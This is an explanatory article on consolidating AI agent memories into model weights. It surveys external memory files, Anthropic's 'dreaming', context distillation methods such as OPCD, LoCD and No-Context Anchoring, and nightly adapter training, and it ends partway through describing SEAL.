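# Consolidating agent memories and contexts into model weights

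## Where an AI agent keeps what it has learned

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose the next step. It comes across things worth keeping, such as a user's preferences or the cause of a recurring error. Most agents keep these as text, in notes and logs outside the model. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, stay as the developer released them. Consolidation means moving the stored text's content into the weights, so that the model can use it without the text.

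Suppose a developer tells a coding assistant on Monday to use Polars instead of pandas in a certain project. Both are Python libraries for handling tables of data, but pandas is older and appears in far more published code. Whether the assistant uses Polars on Tuesday depends on where the instruction was stored.

### From Monday to Tuesday

The assistant will probably write pandas code by default, because its weights were trained on a huge body of text and code, much of which uses pandas. The developer's instruction on Monday to use Polars doesn't change those weights. It goes into the context, the text that the model receives while it works, which also includes standing instructions from the product's developer (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and the files the assistant has opened. The surrounding program sends this text to the model again at every call. ByteByteGo's *How AI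 Agents Manage Memory and Avoid Forgetfulness* explains that the continuity users notice in Claude or ChatGPT comes entirely from this re-sending. The assistant therefore writes Polars for the rest of Monday, but on Tuesday the developer opens a new session with an empty context, and the assistant goes back to pandas. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as saying that the core difficulty of long-running agents is that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

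An agent cannot retain everything by keeping one session open, because a model accepts only so much text at once and its quality falls off before that limit. Anthropic's engineers report that models gradually become less precise at finding and reasoning over information as the context grows. Programs therefore use compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The summary leaves out some content, so an instruction given once in the morning may be lost during a long day's debugging. AAIF's *Agent memory* calls the summary a lossy boundary for this reason, and notes that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can prompt the model to save important points to files before compaction begins.

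Such files are external memory. If the assistant writes "use Polars in this project" to a file on Monday, the program can put that line back into the context on Tuesday. The simplest way is to load the file at the start of every session. Cloudflare's *Conversation state and memory* describes an agent-building kit that does this by inserting persistent blocks of text into the system prompt. But the space is limited. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file called MEMORY.md, according to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article on Anthropic's memory work by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

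The program has to retrieve everything else by searching the store and adding the results to the context. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes the steps for one commercial service. A model reads the conversation, picks out items and labels each as a fact, an event, an instruction or a task. Each item gets a topic key. If the developer goes back to pandas on Wednesday, the new instruction has the same key as the old one and replaces it, though the service keeps the old version. At recall, the service searches by keyword, topic and similarity of meaning, searches the raw messages too, and then ranks what it finds.

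Retrieval can fail even when the right note exists. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked six memory entries before it had seen the task. The right rule reached the context in 40 of the 154 cases where it was available. Keeping outdated notes can also leave an agent worse off than having no memory. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a study in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added notes scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

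The remaining option is to change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The data might be several hundred requests for table-handling code, each paired with a good answer in Polars. The training program measures how likely the model is to produce each answer, calculates small changes to the weights that would make the answer more likely, applies them, and repeats. After this training, the assistant writes Polars even when its context doesn't mention it. It may also do so in the developer's other projects and for every other customer who uses the same weights, and nobody can undo this by deleting a line from a file.

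An adapter avoids part of that problem. It is a small set of added weights, trained while the original ones stay fixed. In the common form called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a layer multiplies its input by *W + BA* instead of by its original matrix *W*, and training changes only the two thin matrices *B* and *A*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536, roughly 0.4 per cent as many. The company could attach a Polars adapter for this one project and remove it on Wednesday, but no one could read the instruction as a sentence in the adapter's weights.

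### Three levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, divide continual learning into three levels by what changes when a system adapts. At the first, in-context continual learning, information builds up over the turns of one session and is lost when the session ends. At the second, storage-based continual learning, the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later turns or sessions, while the weights stay fixed. At the third, parameter-based continual learning, experience after release changes the system's parameters, or weights, and the change persists across sessions. A single system can combine all three.

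The Polars instruction starts at the first level, moves to the second when the assistant writes its note, and reaches the third only if someone trains the model on it. Consolidation is the move to the third level, from either the first or the second.

Other writers divide memory differently, which matters when comparing their claims. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into internal and external. Internal memory includes the weights and the temporary values that a model computes while reading its context, such as the cache of intermediate results that saves it from processing the same text twice. It therefore mixes things that last with things that vanish when the session ends. Anthropic's definition, as reported by 机器之心, is narrower than either scheme. It limits "agent memory" to knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps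 between sessions, and excludes weight changes, in-context learning and compaction. This corresponds roughly to the second of the three levels. The three levels are the most useful of these schemes for asking whether a model itself has changed, because they separate lasting changes to the weights from everything else.

### Complementary learning systems

The usual argument for using the third level as well as notes comes from neuroscience. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that mammals need two learning systems because a single one cannot both record individual experiences quickly and learn what many of them have in common. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, does the first job and keeps the experiences separate. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, does the second by changing slowly. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus replays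 recent episodes and the neocortex gradually absorbs them.

The theory is based on a weakness of neural networks called catastrophic forgetting (or interference). A network stores many things in the same weights, so training it hard on a single new item changes weights that older knowledge depends on and degrades that knowledge. Learning slowly from replayed episodes limits the damage, but a network that only learned slowly would need many repetitions to absorb something that happened once. The fast store keeps a record of the event until the slow learner has absorbed it.

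In *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue for modular memory in learning agents and propose a design that closely parallels the hippocampus and neocortex. A long-term store outside the model acts as the hippocampus, and the core model, which reads from the store in context, acts as the neocortex. The agent adds to the store while it works. At rare intervals, when it has no outside task, the system replays what it has stored and distils the useful part into the core model's weights, then compresses the store and discards some of it.

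The paper bases its case for the second stage on the limits of a frozen model. A store of text either grows without bound or must be compressed so aggressively that it may lose something important. Long contexts take more compute to process and degrade performance. A model that never changes also cannot adapt when its users' needs shift fundamentally. However, the paper describes updating weights as still prone to forgetting and instability, despite a long record of research. The biology makes the two-part design plausible, but experiments on models are needed to establish whether training a language model on its notes works as replay does in a brain.

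### Dreaming with the weights left alone

The theory can also inspire a system that never changes the model's weights. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) opens with the hippocampus and then describes a process the company calls dreaming, in which Claude reviews its logs and notes between sessions, corrects errors and reorganises what it has kept. The slow store here is a better-edited set of files. Thomas writes in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that the memory is saved context the agent can reread, and that dreaming does not retrain the model's parameters.

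An agent that takes notes must judge what will matter before it sees what comes next, and dreaming addresses this problem. Anthropic illustrated the problem with the video game Pokémon Red, in which a player crosses a large map and collects badges by beating the leaders of "gyms". Each model could write and read notes in a folder. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian report, gives the figures. After about ten thousand steps, the older model, Sonnet 3.7, had one badge and 413 files in 225 folders, with close to a million characters in all. Fable 5, released in June 2026, had four badges and ten files with about 43,000 characters. Sonnet 3.7 had created files for individual battles, items and characters, and these went out of date as the game progressed. At one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without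 making a move. Fable 5 left out what the screen already showed, such as its money and position, and wrote down plans and rules it had tested.

This is weak evidence about note-taking. Thomas points out that Anthropic compared one run per model and that the account comes from the developer itself. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model in general, so its better notes can explain only part of the three extra badges.

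The second Pokémon example compares the same model with and without dreaming. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system that runs from an entrance in the west to an exit in the east. A player who steps off a one-way ledge near the entrance lands back on the road already travelled. Claude used a Pokémon Center near the entrance as its landmark, but it had recorded the building as east of the mountain, so on leaving it Claude acted as if it had already crossed the cave. According to Qubit, in the run that kept the faulty note, Claude fell from the ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City on the far side. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same folder. Claude compared its notes with the verbatim log of the session, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. With the corrected note, it went straight back to the cave and reached Cerulean City in just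 under 2,000 steps.

This is only one case, but it is clear why the repair was possible. The error was in a written sentence that Claude could check against the log and replace. If someone had already trained the model on the faulty note, correcting the file would not have corrected the weights.

A larger experiment used dreaming to build a wiki. According to 机器之心, agents running on the model Opus 5 wrote and revised its linked pages over 128 sessions, drawing on about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. The documents contained some 420 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). Anthropic then scored answers to 25 questions against a checklist. With the wiki as the only resource, the share of points met rose from 13 per cent after two sessions to 48 per cent after all 128. Search over the original documents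 reached 53 per cent without the wiki, and the two together reached 61 per cent while saving around 20,000 tokens per question. So the wiki helped most as a guide to the sources. A wiki could also end up longer than its sources, as when Claude produced 203 kilobytes from ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes.

This reviewing uses computing time, and Qubit reports that Anthropic advises rechecking mainly notes that go stale easily or that the model uses often. Google researchers also use the term "dreaming", but for a stage of training that does change a model's weights.

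### What products did by late 2026

Products on the market in 2026 worked mostly at the first two levels. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe in-context learning and memory features as already widely used, and changing weights after release as a research topic. Dorovatas and colleagues find that in the literature on external memory, too, adaptation happens almost entirely outside a frozen core model.

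Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026) reports that most leading vendors were introducing memory products at this second level, with Anthropic, LangGraph and OpenClaw among its examples. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, keeps memory as files. Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents* reports that developers can export these files, trace each change to the session that made it, restore an earlier version or delete the content. A manager who wanted to know why the assistant had switched to Polars could find the line in the memory files and the Monday session it came from.

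Anthropic added dreaming to the same service in May 2026. Dreaming goes over past sessions and memory stores from several agents, so that a lesson one agent recorded can reach the others, whereas compaction works within a single agent's conversation (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), dreaming runs on a schedule, and the customer chooses whether its edits take effect automatically or wait for a person to review them. At launch, memory was in public beta, while dreaming was a research preview that developers had to request access to. Anthropic reports that Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, saw task completion rise about sixfold in its own tests with dreaming, but gives no details of those tests.

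Some proposals for governing AI would ban systems from modifying themselves. A rule that covers only changes to weights may not apply to notes like these, even if an agent's behaviour comes to depend heavily on them.

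## Context distillation, or training a model to do without its prompt

Context distillation is the most direct way to move a note into a model's weights. It uses a teacher and a student, which can be two copies of the same model. Only the teacher has the note in its context. Training changes the student's weights until the student responds much as the teacher does, and after that the note no longer has to be included in the prompt.

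### Two early papers

Context distillation predates most agents. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) turned a raw language model into an assistant by putting fourteen sample conversations in front of every request. This worked, but the conversations took up room in the context and added computing time to each call.

Askell and colleagues trained the model to make the predictions on ordinary text that it would have made with the prompt in front. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have had a different effect, because it teaches a model only that text tends to look like the prompt. Their example is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its context predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on the sentence "use Polars in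 this project" might become more likely to write that sentence but no more likely to write Polars code. On many tests, the model trained with Askell and colleagues' method did about as well as the prompted model, though people who chatted with both preferred the prompted one about 53 per cent of the time. The researchers remarked that repeating the process might resemble giving the model a long-term memory.

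Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned this into a general method. Their teacher's prompt contained instructions and worked examples and, for some tasks, a request for step-by-step reasoning. The student was given little more than the task and learned to produce the final answer directly. On ten language tasks, scored by overlap with reference answers, the student improved from 9.0 before training to 34.7 afterwards, while the teacher scored 43.4. Training had moved about three quarters of the prompt's benefit into the weights, and the student processed about one eleventh as many tokens as the teacher.

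They also tested whether a later round of distillation could replace an earlier one, as would be necessary if the developer went back to pandas. They trained a student to link four tasks to four index numbers, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. The student learned the new links only when the training mixed the input texts of all four tasks. Otherwise, it often ignored the number and picked the task based on the kind of input text.

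### KL divergence

Suppose a note tells an assistant to give distances in kilometres, and its answer so far reads "The offices are 12". The teacher, which has the note, gives "km" a probability of 0.9 as the next word and "miles" 0.1. The student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Training needs one number for the distance between these two sets of probabilities, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions *P* and *Q* it is

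KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) × ln( *P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*) ),

where the sum runs over every possible next word *w*. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. The order of *P* and *Q* matters:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) = −0.301 + 1.664 ≈ 1.36 nats

KL(teacher ‖ student) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15 nats

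KL(student ‖ teacher), or reverse KL, weights each word by the student's probability. Most of its 1.36 nats comes from "miles", which has a high probability under the student but not under the teacher. KL(teacher ‖ student), or forward KL, weights each word by the teacher's probability, so it mainly penalises the student for giving "km" too little probability.

With only two words, those faults are almost the same. A third word separates them. Let the teacher give "km" 0.49, "kilometres" 0.49 and "miles" 0.02, and compare two possible students:

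| | km | kilometres | miles | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| Student B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 0.60 |

Student B writes "miles" half the time, yet it is much closer to the teacher by forward KL because it gives probability to both of the teacher's preferred words. Student A, which has settled on one acceptable word and dropped the other, is closer by reverse KL. Both measures would be zero for a student that copied the teacher perfectly, but real students don't, so the choice of measure matters.

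### Who writes the training text

Next-word probabilities depend on the words that came before, so either the teacher or the student has to write a text on which to compare them. In off-policy distillation the teacher writes it, with the note in view, and the student learns to predict what the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation the student writes an answer without the note. The teacher then reads that answer with the note in its context, and the program records the probabilities the teacher would have given at each position. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for how a system chooses its next action.)

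Off-policy training has a weakness called exposure bias. The student trains only on text the teacher wrote, but in use it must continue its own text. If it starts a file by importing pandas, it must continue from a situation that never appeared in the teacher's Polars files. On-policy training covers such situations because the teacher scores text the student wrote, including its mistakes.

When the same model is both teacher and student and only the context differs, the method is called on-policy self-distillation. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) expresses the training signal for each token as the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. In the first kilometre example, if the student wrote "miles", the signal would be ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and training would make the word less likely. If it wrote "km", the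 signal would be ln(0.9/0.2), or about +1.5.

### Distilling lessons from past attempts

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, combine reverse KL with text written by the student. They call the method OPCD. At each training step the program draws a problem *x* and a context *c*, and the student writes a complete answer *y* from *x* alone. The teacher then processes *c*, *x* and *y* together, and the program computes

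loss = average over positions *t* in *y* of KL( student(· | *x*, *y* before *t*) ‖ teacher(· | *c*, *x*, *y* before *t*) ).

To save memory, it sums over only the 256 tokens that the student considers most likely at each position. It then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss and draws new problems. By default, the teacher's weights stay frozen. Accuracy on the puzzle game Sokoban was 53.9 per cent with a frozen teacher, but 18.8 per cent when the teacher was the same continuously changing model as the student.

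Their main experiment comes close to consolidating an agent's notes. A model attempted a problem, reread its attempt and wrote down general lessons, without seeing an answer key. The researchers combined the lessons from several problems, up to 30, into one context and distilled it. One maths lesson was to fix a position in circular arrangements to avoid counting rotations twice. The games were Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, and Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a small grid without falling into holes. The researchers withheld some of the rules, so the model had to infer them. In one Frozen Lake lesson, the model described the holes as walls, which did no harm because the player has to avoid them either way.

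The table gives percentage accuracy for the version in which the researchers first tested many sets of lessons on fresh problems and kept the best. The Qwen3 models are open models from Alibaba, and the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Task and model | Untrained, no lessons | Untrained, lessons in context | Off-policy distillation | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
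| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

The gains were smaller with lessons picked at random. OPCD still reached 79.7 per cent in maths and 26.5 per cent on Frozen Lake, compared with 77.6 and 20.2 per cent for the untrained model with the lessons in its context.

The student does better without the lessons than an untrained model that can read them. Ye and colleagues explain that the student also practised on training problems that the untrained model never saw, so not all of the surplus can count as transferred experience. In the comparison with off-policy distillation, the 2.3-point lead in Sokoban amounts to only three of the 128 test games. The researchers also saved the student every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, which favours both trained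 columns over the untrained ones.

Qwen3-8B did better on validation problems with extracted lessons in its context than with the raw record of earlier problems and answers. It scored 77.4 per cent with the lessons, 75.1 per cent with no experience in its context, and 70.5 per cent with the raw record. A company that distilled its agents' unedited logs might therefore be training on a context that makes the teacher worse.

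OPCD also worked with system prompts. A three-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta answered 59.4 per cent of medical questions correctly without a prompt and 66.4 per cent with one. Without the prompt, it reached 71.0 per cent after off-policy distillation and 76.3 per cent after OPCD. At classifying harmful text, the same model did about equally well with either method.

### Correcting only the step that went wrong

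On-policy training has its own weakness, since the teacher can only score what the student has written. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, measured the effect. They sorted maths problems by how often a model solved them in 128 attempts, then trained it with hints drawn from its own attempts and the reference solutions. On-policy distillation did better than off-policy on problems the model already solved more than 60 per cent of the time. On problems it had never solved, off-policy distillation helped substantially and on-policy distillation hardly at all, even though the teacher did much better with the hints.

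A second test used invented facts, such as "Sne's coach is Cour", with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. Off-policy students learned all four lengths quickly, while on-policy students learned the shortest answers first and the longest last. The teacher's probabilities for the tenth token of an answer are useful to an on-policy student only if it gets the first nine roughly right, so it has to learn a long answer from the front. The order in which the on-policy students learned the answers fits this explanation, though the test had only eight facts of each length.

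This is a serious limit for agents, because the attempts they could learn most from are often failures, and a failed attempt seldom contains the behaviour that would have worked. Hao and colleagues' method, LoCD, addresses this by letting the teacher rewrite a small part of the attempt. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. If the agent buys a shirt in the wrong colour, the model reads the full record of the attempt and the shop's list of unmet requirements, then identifies the step that went wrong and writes a hint about it. With the hint in its context, the teacher rewrites that step, keeping everything the agent did before it. The loss covers only the tokens of the rewritten step. The student therefore learns from behaviour it could not have produced, in a situation it actually reaches.

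The researchers compared LoCD with OPCD and with TRD, an off-policy method. The figures are percentage success rates. The first row averages eight maths benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks.

| Task | Untrained | OPCD | TRD (off-policy) | LoCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 31.8 | 42.4 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| Programming | 13.0 | 13.7 | 14.6 | 17.2 |
| WebShop | 18.0 | 23.4 | 43.4 | 52.4 |
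| ALFWorld | 22.9 | 24.4 | 18.4 | 33.1 |

The two agent tasks show both weaknesses. In WebShop, OPCD added only 5 points, while the off-policy method added 25. In ALFWorld, where an episode can run to 50 steps, the off-policy method made the model worse. LoCD also beat the strongest other method by 5.6 points in WebShop and 7.5 in ALFWorld.

Hao and colleagues also tested what localising contributes by removing parts of the method. Scores fell when the teacher rewrote everything from the error onwards instead of the single passage, or started from a random point. In the weight matrices they sampled after maths training, LoCD had also visibly changed fewer entries, about 33 per cent against 45 per cent for OPCD and 46 per cent for TRD. They caution that smaller changes to the weights may not be the reason for the better scores.

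The agent results come from one training run per method, so some of the gaps could be luck. All the methods also trained on the student's own successful attempts in full, which accounts for an unknown part of the gain over the untrained model. But the agent tasks used no expert demonstrations. The hints came from the agent's own record and the environment's responses, the kind of material in an agent's logs.

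### Better scores without the content

A rise in test scores after distillation doesn't prove that the content of the notes has reached the weights. Hao and colleagues repeated on-policy distillation on maths, but gave the teacher solutions to other problems, or wrong solutions, instead of the correct ones. The student still improved substantially. When they gave the teacher no solution, only an instruction to reason briefly, the student's average accuracy on three competitions rose by 17.5 points, compared with 10.6 points when the teacher had the correct solutions. An instruction to question every step raised it by only 1.7 points.

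The likely explanation is that a context changes a teacher's writing style as well as the information it can use. Baumann and colleagues found that a teacher with the solution in its context favours short, confident answers and gives low probability to phrases such as "wait, that's not right". A student trained to match this teacher learns the same style. In their maths experiment, the student's answers got shorter and its training accuracy rose, but its accuracy on separate benchmarks stayed flat.

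The researchers tested a correction that uses two teachers, one with a correct solution and one with an incorrect solution. Training moves the student towards the first teacher and away from the second. Both teachers write confidently, so the pressure towards confidence largely cancels, and what remains depends more on which solution is right. The student improved on the benchmarks as well as in training, and its answers did not run out of control. However, the method needs both a success and a failure on the same problem, which an agent that has done a job only once doesn't have. The researchers had to skip problems that lacked one or the other.

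This confusion is less of a problem for a fact or preference that the model could not have guessed, such as who Sne's coach is, because a general change of style would not teach it to the model.

### When the context comes back

An agent's program may well keep loading a note after the model has been trained on it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that this often does harm. They ran on-policy context distillation in 14 combinations of model and task, then tested each student with and without the context it had learned from. In 8 of the 14, returning the context lowered accuracy and made many correct answers wrong. The three-billion-parameter Llama model answered 74.8 per cent of medical questions correctly without its old system prompt and 65.3 per cent with it.

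This can happen because the standard loss compares the student with the teacher only when the student has no context, but training changes the same weights that the student uses to process the context when it is present.

Wang and colleagues take the questions the student gets right without the context and define harm as the share of these that it gets wrong with the context. Harm was 15.7 per cent for the Llama model on medical questions and reached 41.2 per cent for a model playing Frozen Lake. Chance alone would have turned some wins into losses in the games, because the researchers played each game once with the context and once without, and the model chose its moves partly at random. The same applies to maths, where one model had 15.9 per cent harm although its accuracy was practically the same with and without the context. On the medical and safety questions the model always chose its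 most likely token, so chance can't explain the changes there.

Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring (NCA), adds a second term to the loss, the forward KL from the student's probabilities without the context to its probabilities with it. Training holds the no-context probabilities fixed, so this term adjusts only the answers given with the context. Harm fell in 12 of the 14 settings, by 7.2 points on average over all 14. Three of the four game settings account for about two thirds of the total reduction, and the other eleven settings average about 3 points. For the Llama model on medical questions, harm dropped to 1.6 per cent and accuracy with the prompt rose to 75.3 per cent.

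Harm rose in the other two settings. In a maths task, it rose only from 7.1 to 7.5 per cent. In Frozen Lake, with a larger model teaching a smaller one, it rose from 5.6 to 13.3 per cent. After ordinary distillation, the student in that setting still benefited from the context, winning 86.5 per cent of games with it and 73.4 per cent without it. NCA lowered the win rate with the context to 70.1 per cent and raised the rate without it by about one point. Anchoring treats the answer without the context as the one to keep, which is a mistake when the student has learned only part of what the context contains. Accuracy with the context also fell in two further settings where harm had decreased.

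In 8 of the 14 settings, the original model with its prompt was more accurate than the NCA-trained model, whether or not the trained model had the prompt. On Frozen Lake, for example, the larger model won 75.8 per cent of games with the prompt before training. After distillation with NCA, it won 69.5 per cent without the prompt and 65.4 per cent with it. In the other six settings, the trained model was more accurate than the original with its prompt, both with and without the prompt itself, sometimes by a wide margin. Each setting had a single training run, and many of the gaps are only a point or two. Still, for a developer who can keep sending the prompt, distillation often did not improve accuracy.

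The experiments also gave the student back the same context it had learned from, but an agent's notes change. NCA trains a student to answer as if the old note were absent. Wang and colleagues did not test whether such a student would still obey an amended note, such as one telling it to go back to pandas.

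## Turning an agent's experience into its own training data

Context distillation starts from a finished note, but most of what an agent accumulates is raw records, where the lesson worth keeping may be one line in a long debugging session. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find such lessons and turn them into training examples. They propose running this process every night for each user of a coding assistant, so that the assistant starts the next day with an empty context and the previous day's lessons stored in an adapter.

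### One fact, from transcript to adapter

The process has three stages: reflection, synthesis and training. One example fact from Dennis and colleagues is about HMACs, short codes that let the recipient of a message check that nobody has altered it.

In the reflection stage, Claude Sonnet 4 reads the transcript and lists what the assistant should remember. In its entry on HMACs, it writes that Python's standard library has no function called `hmac.new()` and that the assistant should use `hmac.digest()`. Claude makes three lists independently, and the program merges them, dropping entries that share a name. The same fact often remains in two or three versions, which the researchers consider useful repetition.

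In the synthesis stage, Claude writes 20 short conversations for each entry, each with one user message and one answer. In one, the user asks for an HMAC of some data in Python, and the assistant replies with code that calls `hmac.digest()`. The answer doesn't mention the earlier mistake, because the aim is to train an assistant that gets the code right the first time. The other conversations vary the style of question and the length and tone of the answer. Because the merged lists overlap, each underlying fact appears in about 40 to 60 conversations.

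In the training stage, the program fine-tunes an adapter on all these conversations, about 18,000 for each software project in the experiment. The model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion weights. The adapter has rank 16, so its two thin matrices are 16 numbers wide. Training goes through the data eight times (eight epochs) and adjusts the adapter after every eight conversations, which makes roughly 18,000 adjustments.

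The entry about HMACs is wrong, because Python's standard library does contain `hmac.new()`. This error would do little harm, since the recommended function also works, but no stage of the process checks entries against anything outside the transcripts. Fixing the mistake would require correcting the entry, regenerating its conversations and retraining the adapter.

### Why many versions work better than one

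Dennis and colleagues base their use of paraphrases on a study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li of how models memorise facts during initial training. Models that had seen a fact in only one wording memorised it but failed on simple questions phrased differently, while those that had seen many wordings answered reliably.

A plausible reason is that training only teaches a model to predict the next token from the ones before it. If the sole training sentence is "The project allows 100 requests per minute", the model can predict "100" by learning that it follows "The project allows". But a developer who asks how often a client may call the service doesn't supply those words. If twenty conversations ask for the limit in twenty ways, they all share the connection between the project's limit and the number. Strengthening this connection in the weights therefore improves prediction in all twenty,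 rather than in only the one that uses a particular opening phrase.

Dennis and colleagues assumed that the finding carries over from initial training to a small adapter. They did not train a second adapter on one statement per fact to test this assumption.

### Ten software projects and 1,146 questions

The test used ten invented projects, including a command-line tool, a game and a security scanner. For each project, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a conversation of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens between a developer and an assistant, then wrote questions about it. The 1,146 questions fall into three groups, named after types of human memory. The 154 procedural questions ask about corrections, such as the one on HMACs. The 184 semantic questions cover the developer's standing preferences, such as having the assistant change only the code it was asked to change. The 808 episodic questions cover facts about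 the project, such as the address of a database.

The researchers compared consolidation with repeated compaction. In each cycle, they replaced the existing context with a summary one sixth as long and added a new conversation of about 60,000 tokens on the same project. They then questioned the model about the original conversation. After three cycles, they compared this model with one that had no context, only the adapter, which they had trained on facts from the original conversation and all three additions.

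The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first row is for the untrained model without any context, and the last row is for the same model with the whole original conversation in its context.

| | Semantic | Procedural | Episodic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 31.8 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Three compactions | 62.0 | 36.3 | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Consolidated, no context | 94.3 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
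| Full original conversation | 91.1 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

Most of the loss from compaction came in the first cycle, which lowered the score to 43.2 per cent. Consolidation did better than compaction on every project, with overall scores between 73.8 and 87.3 per cent. It preserved preferences as well as the full conversation did, but scored 18 points below the full conversation on corrections, the lessons an agent would most need to stop repeating a mistake.

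Compaction is a weak baseline, however, because the summaries had to be short, while Claude could read every conversation in full before writing the training data. The researchers did not test the obvious alternative of leaving Claude's list of facts as text and letting the model search it. The list averaged about 920 entries per project. If an entry takes 40 tokens, the whole list is about 37,000 tokens, fewer than the conversation that the compacted model had to read along with its summary. The experiment shows that an adapter can hold a project's facts, but not that it works better than a good set of notes.

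Consolidation also held steady at 80 to 82 per cent as the conversations accumulated, but the researchers trained a fresh adapter at each step on the facts from every conversation so far, rather than repeatedly updating one adapter. A company that did the same would need to keep the old facts or a way to extract them again. *ENGRAM* (2026) also trains an adapter on an agent's experience, and it likewise does not assume that the update makes retrieval unnecessary.

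The researchers chose eight passes because the error rate on these same questions was lowest then, at 19.6 per cent. Choosing this way makes the result look slightly better than it should, though later passes made little difference. They would have stopped much sooner if they had gone by a rise in average loss, the usual warning sign of overtraining. This loss, the penalty for giving the correct tokens low probability, was lowest after three passes and had doubled by the twelfth. A small share of tokens caused the rise, because the model had become very sure of other wordings there. Median loss kept falling, and the judge accepted correct answers in different words.

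Claude Sonnet 4 was again the judge. Claude had also written the conversations, the questions, the list of facts and the training data, so its choices about what to remember shaped both the training and the test. The judge compared each answer with the one expected from the conversation, so a model could get credit for repeating the false statement about `hmac.new()`. Qwen, the model being trained, took no part in the conversations and wrote none of its training data, so the test is closer to one model teaching another about a project than to an agent learning from its own work.

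The questions had the same two-message format as the training data and covered only software development. They test whether the model can state a fact when asked, which is easier than applying it unprompted halfway through a long task. Dennis and colleagues did not measure the adapter's effect on general ability. Their reason is that consolidation deliberately devotes capacity to the user's concerns, but this is a good reason to measure the effect. They also did not measure changes in safety behaviour, and they recommend auditing each adapter before use.

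Training took about 1.5 hours on an A100 data-centre processor, or 8.2 hours on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers. The researchers estimate a cost of about five dollars per user per night, including Claude usage and A100 rental. Each run uses far less computing than the thresholds in AI laws.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own self-edits

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which a model writes training data or training instructions for updating its own weights. These are called self-edits, and SEAL also trains the model to write better ones.

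The main experiment used short passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, which serves as the self-edit. The program makes a copy of the model, trains an adapter on the list, and asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. In symbols,

*θ′* = SFT(*θ*, *SE*),

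where *θ* stands for the model's current weights, *SE* for the self-edit, SFT for supervised fine-tuning and *θ′* for the weights of the trained copy. The basic reward is 1 if the copy answers better than the original model and 0 if it doesn't.

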